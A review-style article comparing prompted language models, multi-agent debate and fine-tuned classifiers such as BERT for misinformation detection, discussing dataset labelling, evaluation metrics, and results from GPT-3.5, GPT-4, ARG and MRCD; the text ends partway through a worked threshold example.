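# Language models as judges of misinformation: single GPT-class models, multi-agent debate and trained classifiers

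## The task, the datasets and the three kinds of judge

Veracity classification is the task of assigning a label such as real or fake to a claim or news item. Fact-checkers at newspapers and specialist websites do this by hand, but it takes time and expertise, so they check only a small share of what circulates. Computer scientists have been trying to automate the work for about a decade. Most current attempts use language models, which are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text.

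Recent experiments compare three kinds of automatic judge. A trained classifier is a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that researchers have fine-tuned, meaning that they have adjusted its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) using labelled examples of the task. A language model judge is a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that gives a verdict from a prompt, without training on the task. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a general-purpose model respond to one another before a judge or a vote decides the verdict.

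### What goes in and what comes out

The smallest input is a bare claim. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, count a text of one or two sentences as a claim and anything longer as a paragraph. A judge can assess a full article on features like tone, named sources and internal contradictions, but a fifteen-word claim contains little besides its assertion, so the judge must already know the relevant facts or be given them. Retrieval software can supply them by fetching documents from a web search or Wikipedia and presenting them alongside the item as evidence. Some datasets also record the speaker, the occasion or an accompanying picture, though many experiments use only the text.

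A judge usually outputs one of two labels, and *MCFEND* (2024), which introduces a Chinese news dataset, treats this binary form as the common definition of fake news detection. Other experiments use a six-grade scale, or a score from 0 to 100 for which the researcher must then choose a threshold. A few let the judge abstain. Language models can add a written explanation, whereas a trained classifier normally returns only a probability for each label.

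### One claim, put four ways

Take an invented claim: "Lisbon has banned bicycles from its city centre."

Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the task description and the item. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) used a prompt of a few lines, instructing the model to rate the truthfulness of a quoted statement as 0 (false) or 1 (true) with no explanation. The entire reply to the Lisbon claim would be one digit. In a second version, they asked for a score from 0 to 100. GPT-4 sometimes answered 0.5 when the instructions allowed only 0 or 1, so they wrote a third version that allows 0.5 when the model is uncertain or the statement lacks context. In every version, the model has only its weights to draw on. If Lisbon passed the ban after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, the model can at best make an educated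 guess.

Few-shot prompting puts a handful of labelled examples before the Lisbon claim in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, tried two, four and eight examples and settled on four, two real and two fake. The examples contain no information about Lisbon, but they can give the model some idea of what the people who built the dataset count as fake.

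Either prompt can also use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Adding a sentence such as "Let's think step by step" is often enough to produce this. With the Lisbon claim, the model might write that such a ban would have drawn wide coverage, that it has no record of any, and that the claim is therefore probably fake. In the few-shot version, each example includes a worked rationale, and Hu and colleagues took theirs from the model's own correct answers. Self-consistency is a separate technique that samples several independent answers from one model and takes the most common.

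In the standard form of debate, two debaters with generic roles argue for and against the claim over a fixed number of turns, and a single judge model reads the exchange and decides. *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025) uses this form, with four turns, as a baseline for a more elaborate system. One debater might argue that other cities have restricted traffic in their centres and that the claim is specific enough to be credible. The other might reply that it names no date and no ordinance. Debaters and judge can all be the same model with different instructions. Without retrieval, such a debate contains nothing that a single copy of the model could not in principle have produced, but the hope is that argument brings out knowledge or doubts that one quick answer would leave unused. Other designs use more speakers or replace the judge with a vote, as the panel system ChatEval does.

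The trained classifier receives no instruction at all. Software splits the Lisbon claim into tokens (words or pieces of words), BERT turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and a final layer converts these into a probability *p* that the item is fake. The knowledge of what to look for comes from training. For each labelled example, with *y* = 1 for fake and *y* = 0 for real, the training program computes a loss

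L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. A fake item that gets *p* = 0.9 costs 0.11; one that gets *p* = 0.1 costs 2.30. Hu and colleagues trained BERT in this general way on 5,204 Chinese items and, separately, on 3,884 English ones. The Lisbon claim will score high if it resembles the items that carried the label fake. Perhaps "banned" was common among them. This can work well when new items resemble the old ones, and it makes the classifier heavily dependent on how somebody assembled the training set.

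### Truth and quality

The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model) comes from the related task of rating chatbot answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave this name to the use of a strong model as the rater. Their judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Other variants score a single answer or grade an answer against a reference solution. The judge is measured by how well it agrees with human preferences. Later papers use the term in the same sense. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, reviews judges that score or compare model outputs, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) defines the approach as evaluating another model's outputs, typically against a rubric.

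Judging the quality of an answer overlaps with judging whether a claim is true, since correctness is often one item in the quality rubric and grading against a reference solution resembles checking a claim against evidence. But given two paragraphs about the bicycle ban, a quality judge could properly prefer the clearer and better organised one even if Lisbon never passed any ban. Zheng and colleagues list verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are less accurate, among the hazards. High agreement with human raters on chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell true news from false. The difference becomes a practical problem in debate, because the judge reads two argued cases and has to pick the true one, which may not be the better argued.

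### Where the labels come from

Every score for a judge of truth measures its agreement with labels that someone assigned. The most careful labels come from professional fact-checkers. In *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, Wang (2017) built the LIAR dataset from 12,836 short statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, that the American site PolitiFact had rated on six grades from True to Pants on Fire. At PolitiFact, a reporter proposes a rating and works through it with an editor, and the editors then decide by majority vote (*In Crowd Veritas*, 2025). Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, called the assignment of a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method". The scale also mixes two judgments, because its lowest grade marks a claim as ridiculous as well as false (*Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, 2025).

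Wang read a random sample of PolitiFact's reports and agreed with the ratings at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But he was reading PolitiFact's own case for each rating, so a comparison of two organisations is more informative. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) found a single conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked, after adjusting for minor differences between their ratings. That is reassuring, but most claims never get a second opinion. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker overlapped on only one statement in ten.

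When fact-checkers could reasonably disagree, the issue is often how to read a word. PolitiFact rated False Nancy Pelosi's statement that "everybody" would have lower rates under the health care law, because it took "everybody" to mean every person. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023) describes a case in which PolitiFact took "anyone" to mean "any American" and rated the claim Mostly False. A model that knows all the relevant facts can still get such a label wrong if it reads the sentence more loosely or more strictly than the editors did.

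Researchers make a further choice when they reduce six grades to two. *DeClarE* (2018) counts "half true" as true, while *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counts it as false. These two rules would give opposite labels to at least 2,063 statements in LIAR, or 16% of the dataset.

Snopes25 also uses professional verdicts. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected 448 claims that Snopes editors had checked between January and June 2025, 252 of them false and 196 true. They chose a period after the training cutoff of GPT-4o, the model they were testing, to make it less likely that the model had memorised the verdicts. However, some new fact-checks concern old questions. One claim in the set is that flushing a toilet with the lid open releases pathogens into the air, and training data from before 2025 could include plenty about that. New fact-checks may also become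 a little scarcer, since Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from 464 in 2024.

Labeling articles by source takes much less work. Every article on a site gets the same label, based on the site's reputation. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) give the example of an accurate Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report is labeled unreliable because it appeared in the Daily Mail.

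GossipCop is a dataset of English celebrity news, introduced in *FakeNewsNet* by Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018). The gossip-checking site of the same name scored stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues labelled those below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the site's stories scored below 5, so the researchers needed real ones from elsewhere. They labelled every article they collected from E! Online as real because of the outlet's reputation. The dataset has 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles. No fact-checker examined the real ones individually, and a trained classifier could do rather well by learning to recognise E! Online's house style. Some of the articles labelled fake also seem to be the wrong pages, because the site did not link explicitly to the stories it debunked and Shu and colleagues had to search for them by headline. For example, Zhou and colleagues found an article labelled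 unreliable that reported celebrities' reactions to a terror attack in New York and included the tweet for each reaction.

Social media platforms keep their own rumour lists. Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, introduced Weibo21, a dataset of 4,488 fake and 4,640 real posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, dated December 2014 to March 2021 and covering nine subject areas. Weibo's Community Management Center had ruled the fake posts to be misinformation, and a separate verification service, NewsVerify, had verified the real ones. This was more careful than the labelling of an earlier Weibo dataset, which, according to *MCFEND*, counted a post as real if nobody had marked it as fake. Weibo21 still included posts with nothing to check. Han, Zheng and Tang found "It's heartbreaking!" labelled fake and "Repost on Weibo" labelled real. They removed such posts, along with the longest texts,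 and worked with 2,373 fake and 2,461 real posts. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) lists 4,434 fake posts for Weibo21, so two scores reported on the dataset may well come from different sets of posts.

For half of FakeNewsDataset, Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, gathered 240 genuine news excerpts and paid crowd workers to write a false version of each in a journalistic style. The other half consists of celebrity stories that they checked against gossip-checking sites and other sources, 250 real and 250 fake according to *Dataset of Fake News Detection and Fact Verification* (2021). In one of the crowd workers' pairs, Nintendo launches a games console at $299 in the real version and at $99 in the fake one. The fake version is indisputably an invention, but nobody ever tried to deceive the public with it, and a judge with no memory of the price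 can assess it only by its style.

Some items have no answer that a judge could reach from the text. Pelrine and colleagues assembled LIAR-New, 1,957 PolitiFact statements from late 2021 to late 2022, and three annotators sorted them by whether anyone could assess them as written. They marked 927 as possible, 581 as hard and 449 as impossible. Their example of an impossible statement is "The senator said the earth is flat", since the reader cannot know which senator. Thibault and colleagues extended the exercise to 29 claim datasets, with eight human annotators and one model. All nine concluded that at least half the claims could not be validly assessed without retrieval. For LIAR, more than a quarter could not be assessed even with a web search. They also describe a LIAR-New statement whose words were true but which PolitiFact rated false because it accompanied a fake video. A perfect score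 on such data is therefore suspect, since a judge could reach it only by luck or by picking up cues other than truth. Small gaps between methods deserve some caution for the same reason.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a test set holds 100 items, 20 fake and 80 real. Judge A assesses each item, while Judge B labels everything real.

| | A answers "fake" | A answers "real" | B answers "fake" | B answers "real" |
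|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fake items | 14 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 80 real items | 10 | 70 | 0 | 80 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels. A's accuracy is 84% and B's is 80%, so B scores nearly as well even though it caught none of the fakes.

Precision and recall look at one class at a time. For the class "fake", precision is the share of the judge's "fake" verdicts that are right, which for A is 14 out of 24, or 58%. Recall is the share of actual fakes that the judge caught, 14 out of 20, or 70%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

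F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and comes to 0.64 for A. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a judge cannot earn a good F1 by flagging one obvious fake and ignoring the rest. B catches nothing and gets 0.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. A has an F1 of 0.90 on real items and a macro-F1 of 0.77. B has an F1 of 0.89 on real items and a macro-F1 of 0.44. The gap between them grows from four points on accuracy to 33 on macro-F1.

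Accuracy can also be misleading on actual datasets. Hu and colleagues' GossipCop test set has 1,024 real items and 234 fake ones, so a judge that called everything real would reach 81% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.45. Hu and colleagues report macro-F1, which would reveal this failure to detect fake items.

Han and colleagues' *Beyond Detection*, by contrast, reports F1 for the fake class alone, which has the opposite loophole. A judge that called every Snopes25 claim false would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 56% and an F1 of 0.72, but a macro-F1 of only 0.36. An F1 of 0.72 can therefore be respectable or worthless, depending on which F1 it is and what share of the test set is fake. That share need not match the base rate, which is the share of items in a live stream that are false.

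## GPT-3.5 against a fine-tuned BERT

In September 2023, Hu and colleagues posted one of the first careful comparisons between a language model judge and a trained classifier. They compared GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model that ran ChatGPT at the time, with BERT, and BERT scored higher on both of their datasets. OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times since then, so the scores are outdated. The experiment is still useful because the researchers also studied why GPT-3.5 made mistakes and tried several ways of combining it with BERT.

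### The set-up

The Chinese items came from Weibo21 and the English ones from GossipCop. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates and split both datasets by date, so that BERT was trained on older items and tested on newer ones. Many researchers split at random instead, which inflates the scores of trained classifiers. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, trained BERT on four rumour datasets under both kinds of split. On Twitter 15, a small set of tweets, its macro-F1 was 0.879 with random splits and 0.529 with splits by date. On PHEME, which collects tweets about breaking news, it fell from 0.848 to 0.737, and on an older Weibo dataset from 0.912 to 0.875. Part of the reason is that random splits can put near-copies of the same post in both the training and test data. Many people had posted the same complaint that nobody cared about the driver who died with the actor Paul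 Walker. A random split put six versions of it in the training data and four in the test data, and BERT classified all four correctly.

Scores on Weibo21 differ in a similar way. *MCFEND* reports an F1 of 0.943 for BERT-EMO, a BERT classifier with added features for emotional tone, while a closely related classifier reached only 0.761 in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. The split by date is probably the main reason for the gap, though the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

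GPT-3.5 received zero-shot prompts and few-shot prompts with four labelled examples, each with and without chain-of-thought. BERT was fine-tuned on the full training set in each language, though it read only the first 170 tokens of each item. The comparison is therefore between a model with broad general knowledge but at most four labelled examples and a much smaller model trained on thousands.

### The scores

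| Macro-F1 | Chinese (Weibo21) | English (GossipCop) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.676 | 0.568 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot with chain-of-thought | 0.677 | 0.666 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot with chain-of-thought | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.753 | 0.765 |

BERT outscored GPT-3.5 with every prompt, leading the best one by 2.8 points in Chinese and 6.3 in English, where a point is 0.01. Without chain-of-thought, adding the four examples raised GPT-3.5's score by 4.9 points in Chinese and 12.9 in English. Chain-of-thought had less consistent effects. It added almost ten points to the zero-shot score in English and almost none in Chinese, and it lowered the Chinese few-shot score by 4.4 points. The best prompt differed between the two languages, so comparing BERT with the best prompt slightly favors GPT-3.5, because a user would have had to choose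 a prompt in advance.

Hu and colleagues also report accuracy and the F1 for fake items, and from these one can work out how many fakes each judge caught. If TP is the number of fakes caught and E the total number of errors, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + E), and so

TP = E × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For GPT-3.5 in English with its best prompt, E is about 235 and F1 is 0.519, which implies that it correctly identified 127 of the 234 fakes. The same calculation gives the other counts to within a few items.

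| | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real items called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, GPT-3.5 | 541 | 273 | 246 |
| Chinese, BERT | 672 | 142 | 338 |
| English, GPT-3.5 | 127 | 107 | 128 |
| English, BERT | 139 | 95 | 78 |

BERT's advantage differs between the languages. In English, the two judges caught similar numbers of fakes, but BERT raised 50 fewer false alarms. In Chinese, BERT caught about 130 more fakes but raised about 90 more false alarms. BERT had trained on a set that was 55% fake, and it flagged 52% of a test set that was 42% fake, whereas GPT-3.5 flagged 40%. Part of the Chinese gap therefore comes from how readily each judge answered "fake". In plain accuracy, BERT led by two points, 75.4% to 73.4%, which is weak evidence of an advantage because, with 1,951 test items, each figure has a standard error of about one point.

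The English result is firmer. BERT's accuracy was 86.2%, and GPT-3.5's was 81.3%, about what a judge would get by calling every article real.

### What the model's reasoning relied on

To find out where GPT-3.5 went wrong, Hu and colleagues took 500 items from each dataset and sorted the model's chain-of-thought answers by the kinds of consideration they used. Many answers used more than one kind.

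| Kind of reasoning | Share of Chinese answers | Macro-F1 | Share of English answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style of the text | 65% | 0.706 | 71% | 0.653 |
| Common sense | 71% | 0.698 | 60% | 0.680 |
| Remembered facts | 17% | 0.629 | 24% | 0.626 |
| Other | 4% | 0.649 | 8% | 0.704 |

For comparison, the same prompt scored 0.677 and 0.666 on the full test sets. In a typical argument from style, GPT-3.5 assessed a warning that nearly all of that year's cherries had maggots. It wrote that the tone was extremely urgent and seemed meant to spread panic, and correctly answered "fake". In an argument from common sense, it assessed a claim that a local official had nine properties and six wives and had pocketed the welfare payments of 509 people. It wrote that this was too outrageous to be likely, and again correctly answered "fake".

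GPT-3.5 did worse than average in both languages when it argued from remembered facts. One item reported that a party congress had approved marriage from the age of 18. GPT-3.5 wrote that Chinese law already allowed this and labelled the item real. The law requires men to be at least 22 and women at least 20. Hu and colleagues suspect hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements, which would explain the marriage example.

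The numbers alone are weaker evidence than the example. The factual group contained only about 85 Chinese and 120 English answers, so its scores have standard errors of roughly four or five points, about as large as the shortfall. The group also included only items where GPT-3.5 appealed to facts. If these were mainly harder items, any method might have scored badly on them. Still, the shortfall appears in both languages, and it concerns the ability that a judge of bare claims needs most.

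Hu and colleagues then instructed GPT-3.5 to judge every test item from a single perspective, either style or common sense. They left out factual reasoning because of the hallucinations. The model scored 0.667 in Chinese and 0.611 in English using style alone, and 0.678 and 0.698 using common sense alone. The English common-sense score was three points higher than when the model was free to consider anything. The researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 could produce sensible considerations but was poor at weighing them against one another. That reading is reasonable, although a narrower instruction may also have helped by keeping the model from relying on its unreliable memory.

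### Three votes and an oracle

If GPT-3.5 is bad at weighing its own reasons, a vote might be a better way to combine them. Hu and colleagues tried a vote among three classifiers: GPT-3.5 reasoning from style, GPT-3.5 reasoning from common sense, and BERT.

| Macro-F1 | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| Majority of the three | 0.735 | 0.724 |
| Oracle | 0.908 | 0.878 |

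The majority vote beat both prompted models but did worse than BERT alone. With three voters and two possible answers, the majority differs from BERT only when both prompted models disagree with it. The majority's lower score means that BERT was usually right in these cases.

The vote could have beaten the best single judge if the three had erred independently. Judges that are right 67%, 68% and 75% of the time, which is roughly what the Chinese scores suggest, would then produce a correct majority about 78% of the time. The actual vote scored 0.735, probably because the two prompted models shared many of their mistakes. They were one model reading the same text under two instructions, so when they agreed, the second vote added little information.

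The oracle is an imaginary procedure that always follows a correct voter, so it fails only when all three are wrong. Hu and colleagues take its high scores as a sign of how much combining the voters well could help, and they list the gap between their best system and the oracle as room for improvement.

That seems too hopeful, because the oracle score mainly reflects how often the voters disagree. If coin tosses replaced the two prompted models, both coins would be wrong on a quarter of the 24.6% of Chinese items that BERT got wrong, so the oracle would be right about 94% of the time. In English, its macro-F1 would also be about 0.94. Both figures are higher than the oracle reached with GPT-3.5, even though coin tosses carry no information about the news. Three coins without BERT would still give an oracle accuracy of 87.5%.

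When only two labels are possible and two judges disagree, one of them must be right, so deciding which judge to follow is the same problem as classifying the item. Extra opinions help when the judges make different errors and when something in the item or the arguments indicates whom to trust. A panel or debate built from copies of one model guarantees neither condition.

### ARG: a small model that weighs the large model's reasons

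Hu and colleagues proposed keeping GPT-3.5's reasons and leaving the verdict to a classifier. They illustrate this with a fake Weibo post that claimed to show detailed photographs of the hurdler Liu Xiang's tendon surgery. GPT-3.5 labelled the post real when asked directly. When asked for an analysis, it produced two points that suggest a fake, namely that photographs of real operations rarely become public and that the wording was emotional.

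Their system is called ARG, for adaptive rationale guidance, and works as follows.

1. GPT-3.5 writes two analyses of the item, one about style and one about common sense. Each comes with a verdict.
2. One BERT model turns the news text into vectors, and a second BERT model does the same for the analyses.
3. A cross-attention layer relates each analysis to the news text. It compares every token of one text with every token of the other and uses the results as weights in an average, CA(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V. Here, Q comes from one text, K and V come from the other, and d is the length of the vectors. The output includes a vector for the news as seen in the light of each analysis.
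4. A small network learns to predict, from the analysis, which verdict GPT-3.5 gave. This pushes the system to register which way the analysis points.
5. Another small network learns to predict whether that verdict was correct. From the same information, the system computes a weight for the analysis, separately for each item.
6. The system adds up the news vector and the two weighted vectors, and a final layer converts the sum into a verdict.

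The training program minimises one combined loss,

L = L(verdict) + β₁ L(usefulness) + β₂ L(GPT-3.5's verdict),

where the last two terms come from steps 5 and 4, and β₁ and β₂ set how much they count. The labels for usefulness are available in training because the researchers know which of GPT-3.5's verdicts were correct. On a new item, the system has to estimate it.

ARG needs two analyses from GPT-3.5 for every item, which takes time and money. ARG-D is a version that works without them. It reuses ARG's trained news encoder and final layer, and adds a component whose only input is the news text. This component is trained to reproduce the combined vector that ARG computed using the analyses, by minimising the squared difference between the two vectors. Training one model to imitate another's output is called distillation, which is what the D in the name stands for.

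| Macro-F1 | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.753 | 0.765 |
| ENDEF, a classifier built to rely less on names | 0.765 | 0.768 |
| BERT with the analyses simply attached | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| ARG-D | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| ARG | 0.784 | 0.790 |

ARG gained 3.1 points over BERT in Chinese and 2.5 in English. Hu and colleagues got nearly half of that gain by joining the vectors for the analyses to the vectors for the news and passing both to a final classifier, with no mechanism for weighing them. In terms of accuracy, ARG got about 62 more items right than BERT out of 1,951 in Chinese, and about 20 more out of 1,258 in English. The English improvement is small enough that a rerun with a different random seed might change it noticeably.

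On nearly 80% of the items that ARG got right and BERT got wrong, at least one of the two GPT-3.5 analyses had reached the correct verdict. The oracle score implies that at least one analysis was right on roughly 60% of all BERT's Chinese errors. The difference between the two figures is moderate, and it suggests that ARG was using the analyses.

The claim that ARG learns which reasons to trust is less well supported than its overall scores. When Hu and colleagues removed the usefulness network, the score fell by only 0.3 points in Chinese and 0.8 in English. In *FACTGUARD*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same component in their own system, which first reduces each article to its topic and main events so that style matters less. The system scored 0.801 and 0.805 with their own method of weighting the large model's advice, 0.782 and 0.775 with ARG's method, and 0.778 and 0.780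 with no weighting. They object that ARG learns from whether verdicts were correct, which nobody knows when a new item arrives. This objection is weak by itself, since every classifier learns from answers that will be missing later. Their experiment is stronger evidence against ARG's weighting, which did no better overall than no weighting.

ARG-D kept more than half of ARG's gain without any calls to GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues also simulated a setup where ARG-D classifies every item and the 23% with the least confident predictions go to the full ARG. On the Chinese data, this matched ARG's score of 0.784. This may be the paper's most practical result for a platform with many items and a limited budget.

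### MRCD: two models that label for each other

ARG still needs thousands of labelled items, and no labels exist for a story on the day it breaks. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Collaborative Evolution*. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on labelled tweets about past events, and it scored 0.82 on past events and 0.64 on new ones. In their system, MRCD (Multi-Round Collaboration Detection), a large and a small model use unlabelled posts about the new event to provide training material for each other.

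In the first round, software searches Bing News and a stored collection of articles for texts resembling the post, and uses the four closest by word overlap as examples in the large model's prompt. Since nobody knows whether these texts are true, the system labels them "realistic" or "unrealistic" at random. The researchers base this on earlier findings that examples help a model mainly by showing it the right kind of text, and much less through their labels. In their check on one dataset, Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose model from Meta, had an accuracy of about 0.60 with randomly labelled but topical examples, compared with 0.584 with examples from the older labelled training data and 0.562 with no examples.

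The large model also receives Wikipedia text about the people and things that the post names. It and RoBERTa each give a verdict, and RoBERTa also gives a probability. If they agree and RoBERTa's probability is at least 0.8, the post goes into a "clean" pool with the agreed label. Otherwise it goes into a "noisy" pool. In the second round, the large model draws its examples from the clean pool, RoBERTa trains further on that pool, and both judge the noisy posts again. In one example from the paper, the large model first judged a post real and RoBERTa judged it fake. A round later, both judged it fake, RoBERTa with a probability of 0.82, and the post joined the clean pool. After three rounds, RoBERTa alone labels the posts still in the noisy pool.

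Zhou and colleagues tested MRCD on 469 tweets about the 2015 Germanwings air crash, held out from Pheme, and on 1,426 posts from Twitter16 about events absent from the training data.

| Accuracy | Pheme | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 0.503 | 0.583 |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 0.520 | 0.621 |
| RoBERTa | 0.714 | 0.644 |
| ARG | 0.743 | 0.705 |
| MRCD, with Llama 3 and RoBERTa | 0.788 | 0.772 |

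MRCD improved on RoBERTa by 7.4 percentage points on Pheme and 12.8 on Twitter16. Replacing RoBERTa with FTT, a classifier designed to anticipate shifts in the news, brought accuracy to 0.814 and 0.794. Most of the improvement came from repeating the process, since accuracy after a single round was only 0.717 on Pheme and 0.678 on Twitter16.

Too many rounds reduce the gain from repetition. On Twitter16, RoBERTa's accuracy over five rounds was 0.644, 0.678, 0.772, 0.743 and 0.711. Each round moves more posts into the clean pool, and eventually enough of them have wrong labels that RoBERTa learns from its own mistakes. Stopping after three rounds gives the 12.8-point gain, while stopping after five would have given 6.7 points. These accuracies were measured on the test posts, and someone dealing with a breaking story would have no labels to tell them when to stop.

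The clean pool held 637 posts after the first round, with 75.8% of the labels correct, and 728 after the second, with 87.0% correct. The number of correct labels therefore rose by about 150, from about 483 to about 633, while the pool grew by only 91 posts. The system must have relabelled posts that were already in the pool. The published algorithm doesn't include this step, so another team that followed it exactly might get different results.

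The test is also easier than a real emergency would be. Wikipedia now has a settled account of the Germanwings crash, which did not exist while the tweets were appearing. This hindsight probably explains only a little of the gain, since removing the Wikipedia step lowered the score on Pheme by 1.9 points.

GPT-3.5's near-chance accuracy on Pheme needs a different explanation, which may lie in the labels. Zhou and colleagues list 1,972 fake and 3,830 real tweets in the whole dataset. Mu and colleagues give the same totals for rumours and non-rumours. A rumour in this dataset is a story that was unverified when people posted it, and some of these stories turned out to be true. If the tweets labelled "fake" are in fact the rumours, a language model that correctly called a true one "real" would have been marked wrong. RoBERTa could learn what the labels meant in practice from thousands of examples.

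### How far the result carries

Hu and colleagues concluded that current large models may not be a good substitute for a well-trained classifier but can advise one. They based this on GPT-3.5, because they had no access to the programming interfaces of competitors such as Claude. On the same two datasets, He and colleagues list scores of 0.725 and 0.691 for GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024. These are no better than GPT-3.5's scores with its best prompts. The gap therefore remained with a newer model, but results from a small model are weak evidence about the strongest ones, and wider comparisons with later models have had more mixed results.

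GPT-3.5 had mixed results against BERT on other datasets. *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and four smaller general-purpose models with BERT on three collections of news texts. On Chinese rumours from the COVID-19 pandemic, BERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.940 and GPT-3.5 at best 0.772. On FakeNewsNet, which includes GossipCop, BERT scored 0.713 and GPT-3.5 0.591. But on FND23, a set of English headlines from fact-checking sites, GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought scored 0.588 and BERT 0.558, while Mistral, with only seven billion weights, reached 0.617.

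None of these FND23 scores is good, and they mainly show that accuracy can mislead on a dataset this unbalanced. Vicuna, another small model, had the second-highest accuracy in the comparison, 89%, but a macro-F1 of 0.471. Chen and colleagues describe language models as comparable to trained classifiers at judging text. Some of their accuracy figures support this, but their macro-F1 scores support it on only one of three datasets.

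The larger doubt is that BERT was trained and tested on data from the same source. Splitting the data by date removes near-copies of old stories but not patterns specific to the source, such as the E! Online house style that marks GossipCop's real articles. GPT-3.5 had only four examples from which to learn such patterns. Hu and colleagues did not test BERT on articles from elsewhere, so it is unknown how much of its 6.3-point lead in English comes from these patterns.

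In Chinese, a trained classifier may well lose most of its advantage over GPT-3.5 in catching fakes when the items come from a new source. *MCFEND* reports that the BERT-EMO classifier that scored 0.943 on Weibo21 missed 35% of 817 fake items that a Chinese government-backed fact-checking platform had collected from many sites and apps. In the earlier experiment, BERT missed about 17% of the fakes on Weibo21 and GPT-3.5 missed about 34%. The items differ too much for a strict comparison.

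New events can have the same effect. On Twitter16, whose events were not in RoBERTa's training data, RoBERTa's accuracy was 0.644 and that of GPT-3.5 with four examples was 0.621. Zhou and colleagues took those examples from the test set, which gave GPT-3.5 some advantage. Even so, a lead of two points is small for a classifier trained on 8,839 labelled posts.

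## GPT-4 on political claims: thresholds, transfer and uncertainty

In the same year, Pelrine and colleagues reached a more favourable view of language model judges. They tested GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, on short political statements instead of celebrity news and Weibo posts. GPT-4 matched or beat the trained classifiers in most comparisons, but its lead depended a good deal on how they turned its answers into verdicts.

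### Three results on LIAR from one model

The main test used 1,267 statements from LIAR. The researchers split PolitiFact's six grades down the middle into true and false, so "half true" counts as true. Under this rule, 56.4% of the statements count as true, which is also the accuracy a judge would get by calling every statement true.

The researchers asked GPT-4 for either a 0 or 1 label or a truth score from 0 to 100. A score needs a cut-off above which a statement counts as "true", and the obvious choice is 50. As an alternative, they searched for the cut-off that gave the best F1 on a separate validation set of 1,284 labelled statements, which was 71.

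| LIAR, two labels | Accuracy (%) | F1, weighted by class size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, score, cut-off tuned to 71 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| ConvBERT, fine-tuned | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4, yes/no | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4, score, cut-off 50 | 64.9 | 60.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the six grades | 64.7 | 64.1 |

ConvBERT, a variant of BERT, was the best of nine models the researchers fine-tuned. With 1,267 statements, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so GPT-4's lead of 1.5 points over ConvBERT could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's 68.2% accuracy also comes from a single run, and ten repeats at the same settings averaged 67.4%. Taken alone, the LIAR results therefore support the claim that GPT-4 matched the trained classifiers, which had learned from about 10,000 labelled statements.

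GPT-4 gave no number for 69 of the statements, usually answering that it could not judge them. One of the researchers read all 69 and agreed. They included fragments such as "On banning earmarks", which make no claim. The table uses a random guess for each of the 69 to keep the results comparable with earlier work.

### What moving the cut-off does

Suppose GPT-4 scores eight invented statements, four true and four false.

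| Statement | Label | Score | Verdict at 50 | Verdict at 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 95 | true | true |
| B | true | 85 | true | true |
| C | true | 75 | true | true |
| D | true | 70 | true | **false** |
| E | false | 65 | **true** | false |
| F | false | 60 | **true** | false |
| G | false | 40 | false | false |
| H | false | 10 | false | false |

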